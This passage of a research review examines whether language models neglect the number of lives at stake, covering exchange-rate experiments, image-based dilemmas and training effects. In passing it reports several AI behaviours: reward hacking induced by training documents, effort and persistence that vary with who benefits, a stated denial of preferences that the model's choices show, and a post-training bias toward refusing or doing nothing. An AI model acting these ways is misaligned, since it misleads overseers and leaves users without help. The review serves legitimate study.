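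A tester who controls the model's output could get closer to an answer by editing the reasoning. Suppose a model writes that one programme would treat 200 patients and another would treat 20, and recommends the first. The tester could swap the two numbers in the reasoning, hide the original question, and let the model continue. If it now recommends the second programme, the written numbers influence the choice. If it still recommends the first, something else determines the recommendation, perhaps the programmes' order or descriptions.

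A second check is to keep the original question but replace the reasoning with neutral text of the same length. If the model chooses just as well, the improvement did not come from the content of its reasoning. None of the studies here ran either check on choices about numbers of lives, so the best supported claim is only that asking models to reason before choosing made them save the larger group more often when the prompt gave the size of both groups.

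### What a prompt has to supply

Each car case stated how many people would live under each choice, so a model that began to reason could compare the numbers directly. The donation requests described either the scale of the need or one child's life, but not how many people a dollar would help. Reasoning can't supply that missing number, and a model asked to be rational may instead rely on what the prompt does contain, such as Rokia's food and schooling.

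So the norm can probably affect a choice only when the model has the number of people each option would help, in the same unit. When a described person is competing for the money, the model may also need to be asked to compare those numbers. The car cases gave each victim's age or occupation, but no name, family or photograph, so they don't show whether a model that reasons would still favour the larger group over a child presented with those details.

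To find out, a tester could extend the earlier test in which a described child competes with a clinic for $10,000. The clinic could treat either 2 or 200 patients with the money. Some prompts would state that number and others would omit it. The tester would run each kind with and without a request to compare the options by how many people they would help. The model would always reason before it answered.

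| Patients the clinic could treat | Request to compare by number helped | What a move towards the clinic at 200 patients would show |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | No | The model takes the number into account without a reminder |
| Stated | Yes, and only then does the money move | The model needs the facts and a reminder |
| Not stated | Yes | Nothing about numbers, since the model can't tell 2 from 200 |

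Whether models need the reminder matters a great deal in ordinary use, because people who ask for help with medical bills will seldom give the numbers or ask for a comparison. A charity that uses a model to sort applications can include the numbers and the request to compare them in one set of instructions for every case, if it knows how many people each grant would help.

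## What weights the models' choices express

A model may give little weight to the number of people each option would help, even when the prompt states it. In the best-known attempt to measure such weights, Mazeika and colleagues turned a model's forced choices into utilities, then used these to calculate how many lives in one country the model would trade for a life in another.

### From paired choices to a curve

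The 500 outcomes in the main experiments of Mazeika and colleagues make 124,750 possible pairs, too many to test each one repeatedly. The team started with a random selection of pairs in which every outcome appeared equally often. They put each question to the language model about ten times and fitted the Thurstonian model described earlier. They then chose new pairs of outcomes that had close fitted utilities and had appeared in few comparisons, asked about those, and refitted the Thurstonian model. Two outcomes can therefore have utilities on the same scale even if the language model never compared them directly.

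Some models, when undecided, pick the same letter whichever option it stands for. GPT-4o tended to pick A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick B. Because the researchers swapped the order of the options, a model that always answers A counts as choosing each option half the time. They interpret this habit as expressing indifference, and averaging the two orders did make the fitted utilities better at predicting the models' other choices.

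To study trade-offs, they described outcomes as quantities, such as a number of people from a given country whose lives are saved. They then fitted a curve to the utilities for each group:

U(N) = a ln N + b

Here N is the number of lives, b is the utility of saving one life (because ln 1 = 0), and a is how steeply utility rises with ln N. The curve often fitted very well. The researchers dropped any group for which it fitted badly, so the results would leave out any group whose lives the model weighed by a very different rule.

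On this curve, going from 1 life to 10 adds a × ln 10, or about 2.3a. Going from 100,000 lives to 1,000,000 adds the same amount, although it saves 900,000 more people rather than 9 more. Taken literally, the curve gives each extra life in the larger step 1/100,000 of the weight of each extra life in the smaller one.

| How value depends on the number of lives | Value of going from 100,000 to 1,000,000, compared with going from 1 to 10 |
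|---|---|
| ln N | The same |
| N^0.32, the exponent cited earlier for the death tolls of wars | About 40 times as much |
| N | 100,000 times as much |

On this reading, the models' choices lose sensitivity to large numbers far more than people's comparisons of wars do. A logarithmic curve never stops rising, so it doesn't represent complete scope neglect, but it comes close at the scale of real disasters.

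### Value or consistency?

The fit infers value from how consistently the model chooses, so a logarithmic curve may show how easily the model tells two numbers apart rather than how much it values the lives.

Suppose a model values lives in full proportion to their number, but its estimate of each option is typically too high or too low by a factor of about 1.6. In logarithms, that is a random error with a spread of 0.5. The model chooses whichever option it estimates to be larger, so the chance that it chooses 20 lives over 10 is

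P = Φ((ln 20 − ln 10) ÷ √(0.5² + 0.5²)) = Φ(0.98) ≈ 84 per cent

The model also has an 84 per cent chance of choosing 2,000 lives over 1,000, because the chance depends only on the ratio between the numbers. It values the second step a hundred times as much as the first, but a researcher fitting these choices would conclude that the two steps have equal value and draw a logarithmic curve.

The same ambiguity affects any experiment of this kind, because taking the logarithm of both values doesn't change which is higher. The spacing of the scale depends on assuming that the random variation is bell-shaped in units of utility. If the variation is bell-shaped in logarithms, values proportional to the number of lives produce the same choices.

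A language model receives numbers as digits, so it would be odd for it to misjudge them the way people misjudge the size of a crowd. When asked directly to choose between two amounts of the same thing, a model usually picks the larger. Its choices are more likely to be inconsistent when the options also differ in other ways, for example when the choice is between 100 people in one country and 500 in another and the model has no stable way of comparing them. The fit also includes those comparisons, so the doubt remains even if the model interprets every number correctly.

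Mazeika and colleagues have some evidence that their scale measures more than consistency. They also estimated utilities for lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and compared each with the average utility of its possible results. The two were closer in larger models. There would be no obvious reason for this if the scale reflected only how easily a model tells outcomes apart. Their examples involve money and elections, though, so the logarithmic curve for lives should be tested separately with gambles over numbers of lives.

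The curve also doesn't yield a scope elasticity, because these utilities have no natural zero. If a = 0.5 and b = 1, the elasticity at 10 lives would be about 0.23. Adding 5 to every utility would reduce it to 0.07 without changing any predicted choice. So these curves can't be compared directly with the elasticities of 0.02 from the bird survey and 0.34 from the drinking-water study.

### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

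The most widely discussed result comes from Mazeika and colleagues, who report that GPT-4o's choices implied an exchange rate of roughly 10 lives in the United States for 1 life in Japan. The same method gave a rate of about 10 Christian lives for 1 atheist life.

An exchange rate is the ratio of lives at which the model values two groups equally. If the curves for both countries have the same slope a, the two utilities are equal when

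a ln N(US) + b(US) = a ln N(Japan) + b(Japan)

Collecting the logarithms on one side and taking exponentials gives

N(US) ÷ N(Japan) = exp((b(Japan) − b(US)) ÷ a)

For example, if the slope is 0.5 and the difference in b is 1.15, the ratio is exp(1.15/0.5) = exp(2.3), or about 10. The slope strongly affects the ratio because it is in the denominator of the exponent.

| Slope a | American lives per Japanese life, if b differs by 1.15 |
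|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 10 |
| 0.25 | About 100 |

The model leans towards Japan by the same amount in every row. Only the strength of its response to the number of lives changes. If the model hardly responds to numbers, offsetting even a slight preference for one nationality takes an enormous number of lives.

A ratio of 10 to 1 can therefore come from a strong national bias or from a weak response to numbers. In the example with a slope of 0.5, if the spread around every utility is the same, the model would choose 1 Japanese life over 1 American life exactly as often as it would choose 10 lives over 1 within the same country. The finding that GPT-4o values American lives at a tenth of Japanese lives could reflect scope neglect as easily as prejudice, though most people who read it will think of prejudice. Reporting both a and b would help readers distinguish the two.

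The exchange rate is the ratio at which the model picks each side half the time, so unlike the curve, it doesn't depend on the units of the model's values. A model that weighed lives proportionally and one that weighed them logarithmically could both have a rate of 10 to 1. The estimate still depends on the quality of the fit, and a model that always answers A would also seem exactly balanced.

Mazeika and colleagues summarise each comparison with one figure, which can also hide how the rate changes with the number of lives. If the Japanese curve had a slope of 0.6 and the American one 0.5, with the same difference in b, 1 Japanese life would be worth 10 American lives, but 1,000 Japanese lives would be worth about 40,000 American lives, or 40 each.

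The paper adds that GPT-4o may deny preferring one country's people if asked outright, but gives no count of how often it does. A denial would match the norm that every life counts equally but conflict with the weighting expressed in the model's choices. However, the forced choices may exaggerate that weighting.

### Repeating the experiment

One person reran the experiment with the released code and found a rate of 6.2 American lives per Japanese life, somewhat below the published figure. They then changed the wording of the question. The original question was which of two states of the world the model would prefer, such as 600 Christians being saved from terminal illness or 500 Muslims being saved from it. A model could take this as a question about which piece of news is more welcome. News that an American has survived malaria, for example, is partly bad, because it means someone in the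 United States had malaria.

The new wording made the cost explicit by adding to each option that the people in the other group die.

| GPT-4o's exchange rate | Original wording | Deaths stated |
|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |

Under the equal-slope formula, the difference in b between the two countries, divided by the slope, fell from about 1.8 to 0.5. Once the deaths were explicit, the model might have given less weight to nationality or responded more to the numbers. The rates alone can't show which. A rise in the slope would matter for scope neglect because it would mean that a model gives more weight to numbers when the prompt spells out who dies.

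The original team replied that a question about saving people from terminal illness makes it fairly clear that only one group survives. They added that letting the model reason first brought the rates much closer to one to one. This fits the finding that models saved the larger group more often in the car cases when they reasoned before choosing. When researchers in another experiment let GPT-4o give a neutral answer, it consistently valued lives in different countries equally. Forcing a choice may make a very slight preference look like a policy.

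Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's exchange rates depend on the task it is doing in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*. They had five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose between outcomes with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The models could reason at some length before choosing. Across 50 outcomes, the order of broad categories stayed much the same, but exchange rates shifted by a median factor of 2.47. A shift of that size would turn a rate of 10 to 1 into about 4 to 1 or 25 to 1.

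This seems to contradict Mazeika and colleagues, who found that utilities barely changed when they translated the questions, added typing errors or placed them after long software logs. But they measured stability by the correlation between whole sets of utilities, which can miss changes of this kind. If the slope is 0.5, a shift of 0.45 in one group's utility multiplies an exchange rate by 2.47. The utilities in their checks ran from about −3 to 3, so such a shift would hardly change the order of outcomes as different as receiving a kayak and an asteroid hitting the Earth.

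GPT-4o is now an old model. *ai white lives dont matter* (2025), an article in the online magazine Pirate Wires, repeated the exchange-rate experiment on models current in October 2025 and added categories for race, sex and immigration status. Of the models tested, only Grok 4 Fast valued lives roughly equally across race and sex. GPT-4o was therefore not the only model with unequal rates, although the objections about wording apply to this rerun too.

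### When the dilemma is in a picture

Changing only the numbers and counting how often a model's decision changes tests more directly whether numbers matter. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this with six models that can process both images and text in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*. They used nine dilemmas in which acting saves one group of people but sacrifices another. They varied the ratio of lives saved to lives lost across seven values, from 1:10 to 10:1, and kept the characters' other traits fixed or hidden.

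Each model was given the dilemmas in three forms. In the first, it chose from a short text description. In the second, it chose directly from an image of the scene that included the description as text. In the third, it wrote a caption describing the image and copying out its text, then chose from the caption alone. The caption adds detail about the scene without the image itself, so comparing the three forms shows whether the detail or the image caused any change in the choices.

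With text, most models rarely acted when the sacrifice was large, and acted more often as the ratio improved. The results with captions were similar. With images, the ratio often made less difference to whether the models acted.

| Model | Text | Image |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-90B | Acts in 10% of cases at 1:10 and 60% at 10:1 | Acts in 30–35% of cases at every ratio |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | Acts in about 10% of cases | Acts in nearly all cases, whatever the ratio |

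LLaMA-3.2-90B's rate of acting rose by 50 percentage points across the range when it read the dilemmas as text, but varied by no more than 5 points when it saw them as images. Yang and colleagues also report that, with images, Qwen3-VL-8B barely distinguished between saving one life and saving five, while the larger Qwen3-VL-32B was more consistent.

All the models could copy out the text in the images with more than 95 per cent similarity, so they could read the numbers, but they may not have used them when deciding. Yang and colleagues compare the effect to fast, intuitive thinking in people, but the curves show only what the models chose. Testing the models on images of the same words on a blank background would help to explain the effect. The likely cause would be the image format if the curve stayed flat, or the picture of the people if it recovered.

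The text results should also lower expectations, since LLaMA-3.2-90B refused to act in 40 per cent of cases even at 10:1. As in the hostage dilemma, a rule against killing could explain this without scope neglect. The flat curve with images is harder to explain this way, because even someone with such a rule would have more reason to act when ten people would live than when one would. The model still acted in about a third of the image cases, seemingly for reasons unrelated to how many people would survive.

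This is worrying for anyone who plans to give models photographs from a disaster along with the number of victims. The charity in the previous section might do better to have the model write a description first and base its recommendation on the description.

### Do the weights guide conduct?

The Pirate Wires article raises the concern that the US military could end up valuing some nationalities' lives above others because its analysts consulted a model. This concern assumes that weights inferred from forced choices carry over to advice and other work.

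Mazeika and colleagues offer limited evidence that models' rankings carry over to open-ended questions. They asked models, for example, which painting in a particular museum they would save from a fire, and compared the answers with utilities already estimated for those models. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time. This suggests that the rankings are not merely a product of asking models to pick a lettered option, but the test covered only answers to questions, not actions.

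Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first estimated utilities for seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. Each outcome was either a policy or a number of lives saved within a particular nationality, religion or animal species. The utilities predicted about 94 per cent of the choices not used to fit them, so the orderly preferences found in older models also appear in newer ones.

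The researchers then asked each model to write an essay, a grant abstract or a report on a technical incident, or to translate a text from Chinese. The prompt presented the task as a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's entry won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking, and in the other it came from the bottom third. Three language models judged the pairs of entries without seeing the promises, and the researchers excluded ties. They also ran comparisons with other changes to the prompt.

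| Prompt | Compared with | Share of comparisons won by the first prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Plain instruction to try harder | No such instruction | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome mentioned | 40.5% |

The preferred outcomes made no reliable difference. The 95 per cent interval ran from 48.7 to 53.6 per cent, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear benefit. Telling the models to try harder improved their work in 25 of the 28, which rules out the simplest explanations for the lack of effect, that the models were already working as well as they could or that the judges couldn't see a difference. The models also did worse work when success would fund something harmful, so the promised outcomes did sometimes affect their work.

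But effort is a questionable measure of concern about lives. People generally want a model to translate a document equally well whoever benefits, and a model could meet that standard while giving lives great weight. The test also didn't isolate the effect of numbers, because outcomes could differ in who was saved as well as how many. A version where the promised outcome was saving either 10 or 1,000 people of the same nationality would isolate it, but finding no difference in quality would be weak evidence of scope neglect in models that don't try harder for any outcome they prefer.

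Advice is a better test, because giving it means choosing which outcomes to support. In an experiment cited by Zhou and Ackerman, Slama and colleagues (2026) found that models' preferences predicted which donations they recommended and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. These results are consistent, since a preference for one charity may affect a recommendation between charities without affecting the quality of an unrelated translation. The recommendation matters far more to someone using a model to allocate aid.

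Models' preferences may sometimes affect their work as well. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values shape their answers, includes a task in which a model's work leads to a donation, and reports that how long models persisted depended on who would receive the money. Quality may not vary in the same way, since a model could give up sooner on tasks for a cause it disliked but write equally well on every task it completed.

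Questionnaires may also exaggerate models' concern for others. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares preferences estimated from simple one-off decisions with preferences inferred from how the same models play strategic games. The one-off decisions implied more concern for the other player's payoff and for the environment than the games did. The weight on the environment was high for every model in the one-off decisions and much lower in the games. If the same holds for numbers of lives, a model could respond to them in a survey but give them little weight when pursuing its own objective.

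### Endorsing a principle and applying it

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared models' general principles with their choices in specific cases. They asked each general question in ten wordings to see how often a model endorsed a principle, then presented scenarios and counted how often it chose the option that followed from it. Their simplest measure is the difference between the two:

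deviation = |share of scenarios where the model follows the principle − share of wordings where it endorses it|

Across 23 sets of questions, the average gap between endorsing a principle and following it was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A model would score 0.37 if it endorsed a principle 90 per cent of the time and followed it 53 per cent of the time. On moral dilemmas, GPT-4.1 scored 0.24 and Gemini 0.42, but these scores are based on only four sets of questions. Some of the general questions asked what people do, such as whether they value looks over money in a partner, so a gap there may only reflect the difference between how the model describes people and what it chooses itself.

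In one of their examples, GPT-4.1 answered yes when asked whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It also chose to have a self-driving car swerve and hit one person instead of five, but it chose not to swerve when that would hit two people to save the five.

Gu and colleagues count the last answer as a departure from the stated principle. But the two are compatible, because agreeing to sacrifice one person for five doesn't commit anyone to sacrificing two for five. A model might require at least three lives saved for every life lost. The decision was sensitive to numbers, since changing one person to two reversed it, though someone who cared only about the total number of survivors would swerve both times.

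The model's explanation, that swerving would actively harm two people who were not otherwise at risk, was less convincing. The single person in the earlier case wasn't otherwise at risk either, and GPT-4.1 had chosen to hit them. Since the same reason applied equally to both cases, the number of people seems to have made the difference.

Gu and colleagues also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet but left it out of the comparison because it stayed neutral on about 84 per cent of the general questions. It did choose when they gave it concrete scenarios. A model like this may stay neutral when asked whether numbers of lives should count, even if it weighs those numbers in a concrete case.

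## Which part of training decides

A gap between the principle a model endorses and the choices it makes could come from any stage of its training. The training text might contain too little criticism of scope neglect, or present it in a form that models learn badly. Post-training might also change whether a model applies the norm of counting lives that it learned from text.

To investigate this, developers could train copies of one model that differ in a single respect and test their choices about numbers of lives. So far the evidence is less direct. The closest experiments on training text concern animal welfare, and much of the evidence on post-training comes from comparing already released models.

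### Editing Wikipedia for language models

A volunteer group called the Pro-Animal Wikipedians adds sourced passages about animal welfare to Wikipedia, which nearly every major training corpus includes. The group has made 125 edits to 115 pages. Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026), in *Small edits, large models*, looked for the influence of these edits on language models. (Gnauck belongs to the group.)

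Training on a document slightly raises or lowers each of a model's adjustable numbers. If those changes resemble the ones that would improve the model's answer to a question, the document probably helps it answer that question. By this measure, edited passages made up 68 per cent of the most influential documents for questions about animal welfare. For other questions about the same companies and people, they made up 52 per cent, about what chance would produce. A second method estimates what would change if a document were left out of training. By that method, the ten most influential documents for animal welfare questions were all edited passages in each of five training runs.

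This is good evidence that, as expected, text about a topic helps a model predict more text about it. Half the documents in the second experiment were edits, but 125 edits would be a tiny fraction of a real training corpus. The study measured prediction, and a model can get better at predicting what advocates write without coming to agree with them.

### Asserting a position or describing a scene

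In a follow-up study, *Assert, don't describe*, Brazilek and Dunn (2026) tried to measure which side a model favours. They used 1,000 pairs of short passages, 100 for each of ten features of style. The passages in a pair cover the same topic and are meant to differ in only one feature. In one pair for emotion words, for example, a crew member finds a "trembling, frightened" animal in a ventilation shaft in one passage and a "motionless" animal in the other.

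For each feature, the researchers trained one copy of a base model on the 100 passages with it and another on the 100 without it. They repeated this five times with different random settings, using Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, which is roughly seven times larger.

The test had 50 questions, each with two ready-made answers. One answer sided with the animals, while the other acknowledged the concern but reached a different conclusion. The two answers shared nearly all their vocabulary about animal welfare, so a model couldn't favour the first just because it had learned words like "cruelty". Brazilek and Dunn had found this problem in an earlier attempt, where two features seemed to have strong effects that almost vanished once they matched the vocabulary. They scored each model as follows:

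score = average log-probability per token of the pro-animal answer − the same average for the other answer

Before this training, Llama scored 0.77, which means the pro-animal answer was typically about 2.2 times as probable per token. Mistral scored 0.59. Both models gave the pro-animal answer a higher per-token probability on 48 of the 50 questions.

| Feature of the training passages | Effect on Llama's score | Effect on Mistral's score |
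|---|---|---|
| Certainty | +0.192 | +0.013 (not significant) |
| Moral vocabulary | +0.174 | +0.073 |
| Emotion words | +0.171 | +0.043 (not significant) |
| Evaluative claims | +0.164 | +0.039 (not significant) |
| Story structure | +0.162 | +0.029 |
| Severe harm | +0.103 | +0.110 |
| Happening now rather than years ago | +0.069 | +0.069 |
| First person | Not significant | Not significant |
| Concrete sensory detail | −0.064 | −0.072 |
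| Hedging | −0.142 | −0.095 |

Each figure is the difference between the copies trained with and without the feature. The largest, 0.192, means that each token of the pro-animal answer is about 21 per cent more probable relative to the other answer. On Llama, most of the training lowered the score whichever passages the researchers used. For example, the score fell to 0.66 for the copy trained on passages with emotion words and to 0.49 for the copy trained on passages without them. Some of the positive effects therefore mean that the score fell less with the feature than without it.

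Brazilek and Dunn conclude that a model learns a position from text that asserts one, but learns only the scene from text that describes a scene. Their own examples fit this poorly. In one passage of the certainty pair, sensors have "conclusively confirmed" where a trapped animal is, while in the other the data are preliminary. Neither passage takes a position on how to treat animals, yet certainty had the largest effect on Llama.

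The copies may have learned only to prefer assertive writing. Brazilek and Dunn acknowledge that the pro-animal answers tended to be slightly more declarative and the others more concessive, so a model that preferred declarative answers would score higher even if it gave animals no more weight.

Certainty and hedging are also nearly opposite contrasts, but on Mistral hedging changed the score by 0.095 and certainty by only 0.013. The results may therefore depend heavily on the particular passages, and repeating the training with the same passages can't correct for that.

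The number of animals was not one of the ten features, and the study reports no test of how that number affected the answers.

If the effects of style carry over to writing about people, they don't clearly favour the critics of scope neglect. Critics assert positions and use moral vocabulary, but an appeal for a hungry child also has emotion words, severe harm, urgency and a story, all of which raised the score on Llama. Cost-effectiveness reports count lives most carefully, but they often hedge their estimates, and hedging lowered the score on both models.

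Neither animal study varied how much criticism of scope neglect a model read. A tester could vary this by training copies of a small model on descriptions of paired rescues. In 0, 10 or 50 per cent of the descriptions, depending on the copy, the text would add that rescuing more people matters more. The other descriptions would include a sentence of similar length and tone about something else. The tester would then ask each copy, in separate conversations, how much a ministry should spend to save 10 people or 1,000. If the share of criticism matters, scope elasticity should rise with it.

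### Acting on a principle that a model has only read about

Criticism of scope neglect in the training text can affect a model's choice only if the model uses a principle that the prompt doesn't mention. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning. It is harder than following a lesson placed just before a donation request, which is how Raiyan taught models about the identifiable victim effect in an experiment.

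Berglund and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *Taken out of context* (2023). They trained models on descriptions of invented chatbots, including one called Pangolin that answers in German, but not on any examples of its answers. When later prompted for a reply from Pangolin, with no mention of German, the models could produce one in German. This worked only when the training text described each chatbot in many wordings, and larger models did better. The models were versions of GPT-3 and the first LLaMA, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

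Critics have explained scope neglect in many ways, so the need for many wordings is not a great obstacle to learning about it. The team also found that models could learn which of two invented sources was more reliable and follow that one. This is evidence against the theory of metacognitive myopia, which holds that nothing in training leads a model to discount an unreliable text.

*Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025) later reported a similar effect on behaviour. Researchers at Anthropic trained a model on documents claiming that Claude exploits flaws in how developers reward it, again without examples, and the model became more likely to behave that way. Further post-training removed the most severe behaviour, so the effect of such documents on behaviour may not last until release.

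In both experiments, the documents described how an AI system behaves, and the researchers then tested the model in the role of that system. Criticism of scope neglect describes how people behave and how they ought to. A model might learn that people neglect numbers and still give the same advice as before. A charity appeal also contains no cue as clear as the name Pangolin, unless someone mentions scope neglect.

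A researcher could test whether this difference matters by training one copy of a model on documents saying that AI assistants compare how many people each option would help, and another copy on documents saying that economists recommend doing so. If only the first copy's choices changed, adding more of the existing criticism to the training text would probably have little effect.

### One pair of Llama models

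The main evidence that post-training strengthens the response to stories comes from Raiyan, who gave the $5 donation test to the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model. The child's advantage grew from a Cohen's d of 0.47 in the base version to 1.38 in the post-trained version.

| Llama 3 70B | Gift to the named child | Gift to statistical victims | Gap | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
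| Base model | $3.11 | $2.25 | $0.86 | 0.47 |
| After post-training | $5.00 | $4.01 | $0.99 | 1.38 |

In dollars, the gap grew by only 13 cents. Most of the rise in d came from a narrower spread of answers, which these figures imply fell from about $1.83 to about $0.72. If the spread had stayed the same, d would have risen only to about 0.54. The post-trained model was much more generous to everyone and much more consistent, but it favoured the child by only slightly more money. (It gave the child the maximum on average, so the $5 limit may have hidden a larger gap.)

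Raiyan also tested the base and post-trained versions of the smaller Llama 3 8B, but their results can't be usefully compared. The post-trained version answered $5 every time, and the base version often failed to follow the required format, leaving too few usable answers. Raiyan calls these comparisons quasi-experimental because the two versions of a model can differ in other ways, such as the data they learned from.

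Even a clear result from one pair would be weak evidence about post-training in general. Some post-trained models in the same experiment favoured the child and others the statistical victims, so post-training doesn't leave every model with the same preference. Raiyan also cites as evidence that GPT-OSS-120B favoured the child far more than GPT-OSS-20B did, but both models are post-trained, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of post-training.

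### Learning from preferred answers

In post-training, supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers is often followed by direct preference optimisation. This method trains the model on pairs of answers to the same request, making the preferred answer more probable relative to the other.

Samway and colleagues tested four open models on their self-driving car cases after each of these steps. They report that preference training consistently raised the score for saving the larger group. Choosing at random would score 0.5 on average. Three of the models scored as follows.

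| Model | After imitating examples | After preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Instella 3B | 0.50 | 0.62 |

This is better evidence about post-training than the Llama pair, because it separates two steps and the effect goes in the same direction in several models. Samway and colleagues suggest that the preference data may favour saving larger groups.

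Preference training might also make a model better at using any numbers in the prompt. Testing the same models on choices between one crate of food and five would help separate these explanations. If preference training also made them more likely to choose five crates, the change might have little to do with human lives.

After preference training, three of the four models made choices that saved more people, yet a larger share of the reasons they gave were about duties. Here too, the reasons poorly reflected how the models weighed numbers.

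These results are compatible with Raiyan's. Post-training could make a model respond more strongly both to a described child and to numbers in the prompt. The car cases had no named victims, so they don't show which effect would be stronger.

### Swapping the training examples

Researchers can separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training more directly by giving different base models the same post-training. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two sets of example answers. They ran each combination three times, with different random settings.

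They then measured 32 cognitive biases, including framing and anchoring, by comparing each model's answers to a neutral prompt with its answers to a prompt containing something that tends to bias people. Each bias received a score between −1 and 1, with 0 meaning no systematic bias. They treated each model's 32 scores as the coordinates of a point and checked whether models were closer together when they shared a base or when they shared example answers.

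| Models grouped by | Average distance within a group | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| Example answers | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| Random assignment | 1.253 | 1.267 |

Models with different bases were about 12 per cent further apart than models with the same base. Models trained on different example answers were only about 4 per cent further apart than models trained on the same ones. The base model therefore mattered more, although the groups still overlapped a good deal. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had trained showed the same pattern.

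Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases mainly originate in pretraining. But the two base models, OLMo and T5, showed almost no bias on three measures that the paper reports separately, scoring between −0.03 and 0.09. After their original post-training, they scored between −0.32 and 0.53. On one of these measures, which tests whether prior beliefs interfere with judging an argument, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50.

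When the researchers swapped the example answers, most models based on OLMo still scored negative on this measure, and most based on T5 scored positive. So on this measure the bias appeared only after post-training, but its direction depended mostly on the base model. If scope neglect works the same way, the same examples might lead one model to count lives but not another.

Scope neglect is not among the biases the paper names. OLMo and T5 also differ in design and size, not only in training text, so the experiment doesn't show that the mix of text caused the difference. The researchers' own post-training didn't include ratings or rewards, which could change a model more than imitating examples does.

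### A preference for doing nothing

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) traced two biases to post-training in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. They compared language models with 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. In dilemmas where costs and benefits conflicted with moral rules, the models leaned more towards inaction than people did.

The models' altruism also depended on whether it required action. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, they chose the altruistic option about half the time when it meant acting and 99.25 per cent of the time when it meant doing nothing. People chose it about half the time in both cases.

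Most models also tended to answer no, however the researchers worded the question. For example, a model might say no both when asked whether to leave a meeting to help a roommate and when asked whether to stay in the meeting. On everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, this bias ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 percentage points across four models, compared with 4.6 points for people.

Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to look for the source of the biases. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports that the chatbot version showed both biases, while the base model and Centaur, a version trained on the results of psychology experiments, showed neither. Further training therefore doesn't always produce these biases, and the cause is probably specific to chatbot training. Maier blames efforts to make the model's behaviour match what the company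 and its users consider good, but comparing three versions can't show which part of chatbot training was responsible.

This result is compatible with that of Itzhak and colleagues, though the two seem to conflict. Cheung and colleagues held the base model fixed, so they could not tell whether the same chatbot training would affect another base model differently. The bias toward inaction may also be unusual, because developers train chatbots to be cautious and to refuse some requests.

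Both of Cheung's biases can be mistaken for scope neglect. If a tester asks whether to send a plane to save 10 people, then asks the same question about 1,000, a model that nearly always answers no will seem to ignore the number. A model biased toward inaction could also seem to ignore it in dilemmas where saving the larger group requires action. A fairer test would make both options involve acting and would ask each question twice, with the meanings of yes and no swapped.

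### Written principles about numbers

Developers can also tell a model directly that numbers matter. Anthropic's constitution, which the company published in January 2026 and uses in training Claude, instructs Claude to consider how many people would be affected when deciding whether to help with something that could cause harm, along with other factors such as the harm's severity and reversibility. OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, takes a different approach to the worst harms. Its late-2025 edition rules out help with genocide and weapons of mass destruction.

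These passages concern harm that a model might contribute to, so they don't directly cover a choice between two rescues. Anthropic's instruction makes the number affected relevant but doesn't specify how much weight to give it, so a model with any scope elasticity above zero could follow it. A ban on helping with mass killing limits what a model may do, but doesn't specify how much more 1,000 deaths matter than 10.

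The constitution's instruction about numbers also doesn't show that the training worked. Raiyan tested Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released the month after it published the constitution, but never varied how many people a gift would help, so we can't tell from the results whether the instruction had any effect. Anthropic could find out by training one copy of a model on the full constitution and another on a version without the passage about numbers, then asking both to weigh the same benefit against a risk to 10 people or to 10,000.
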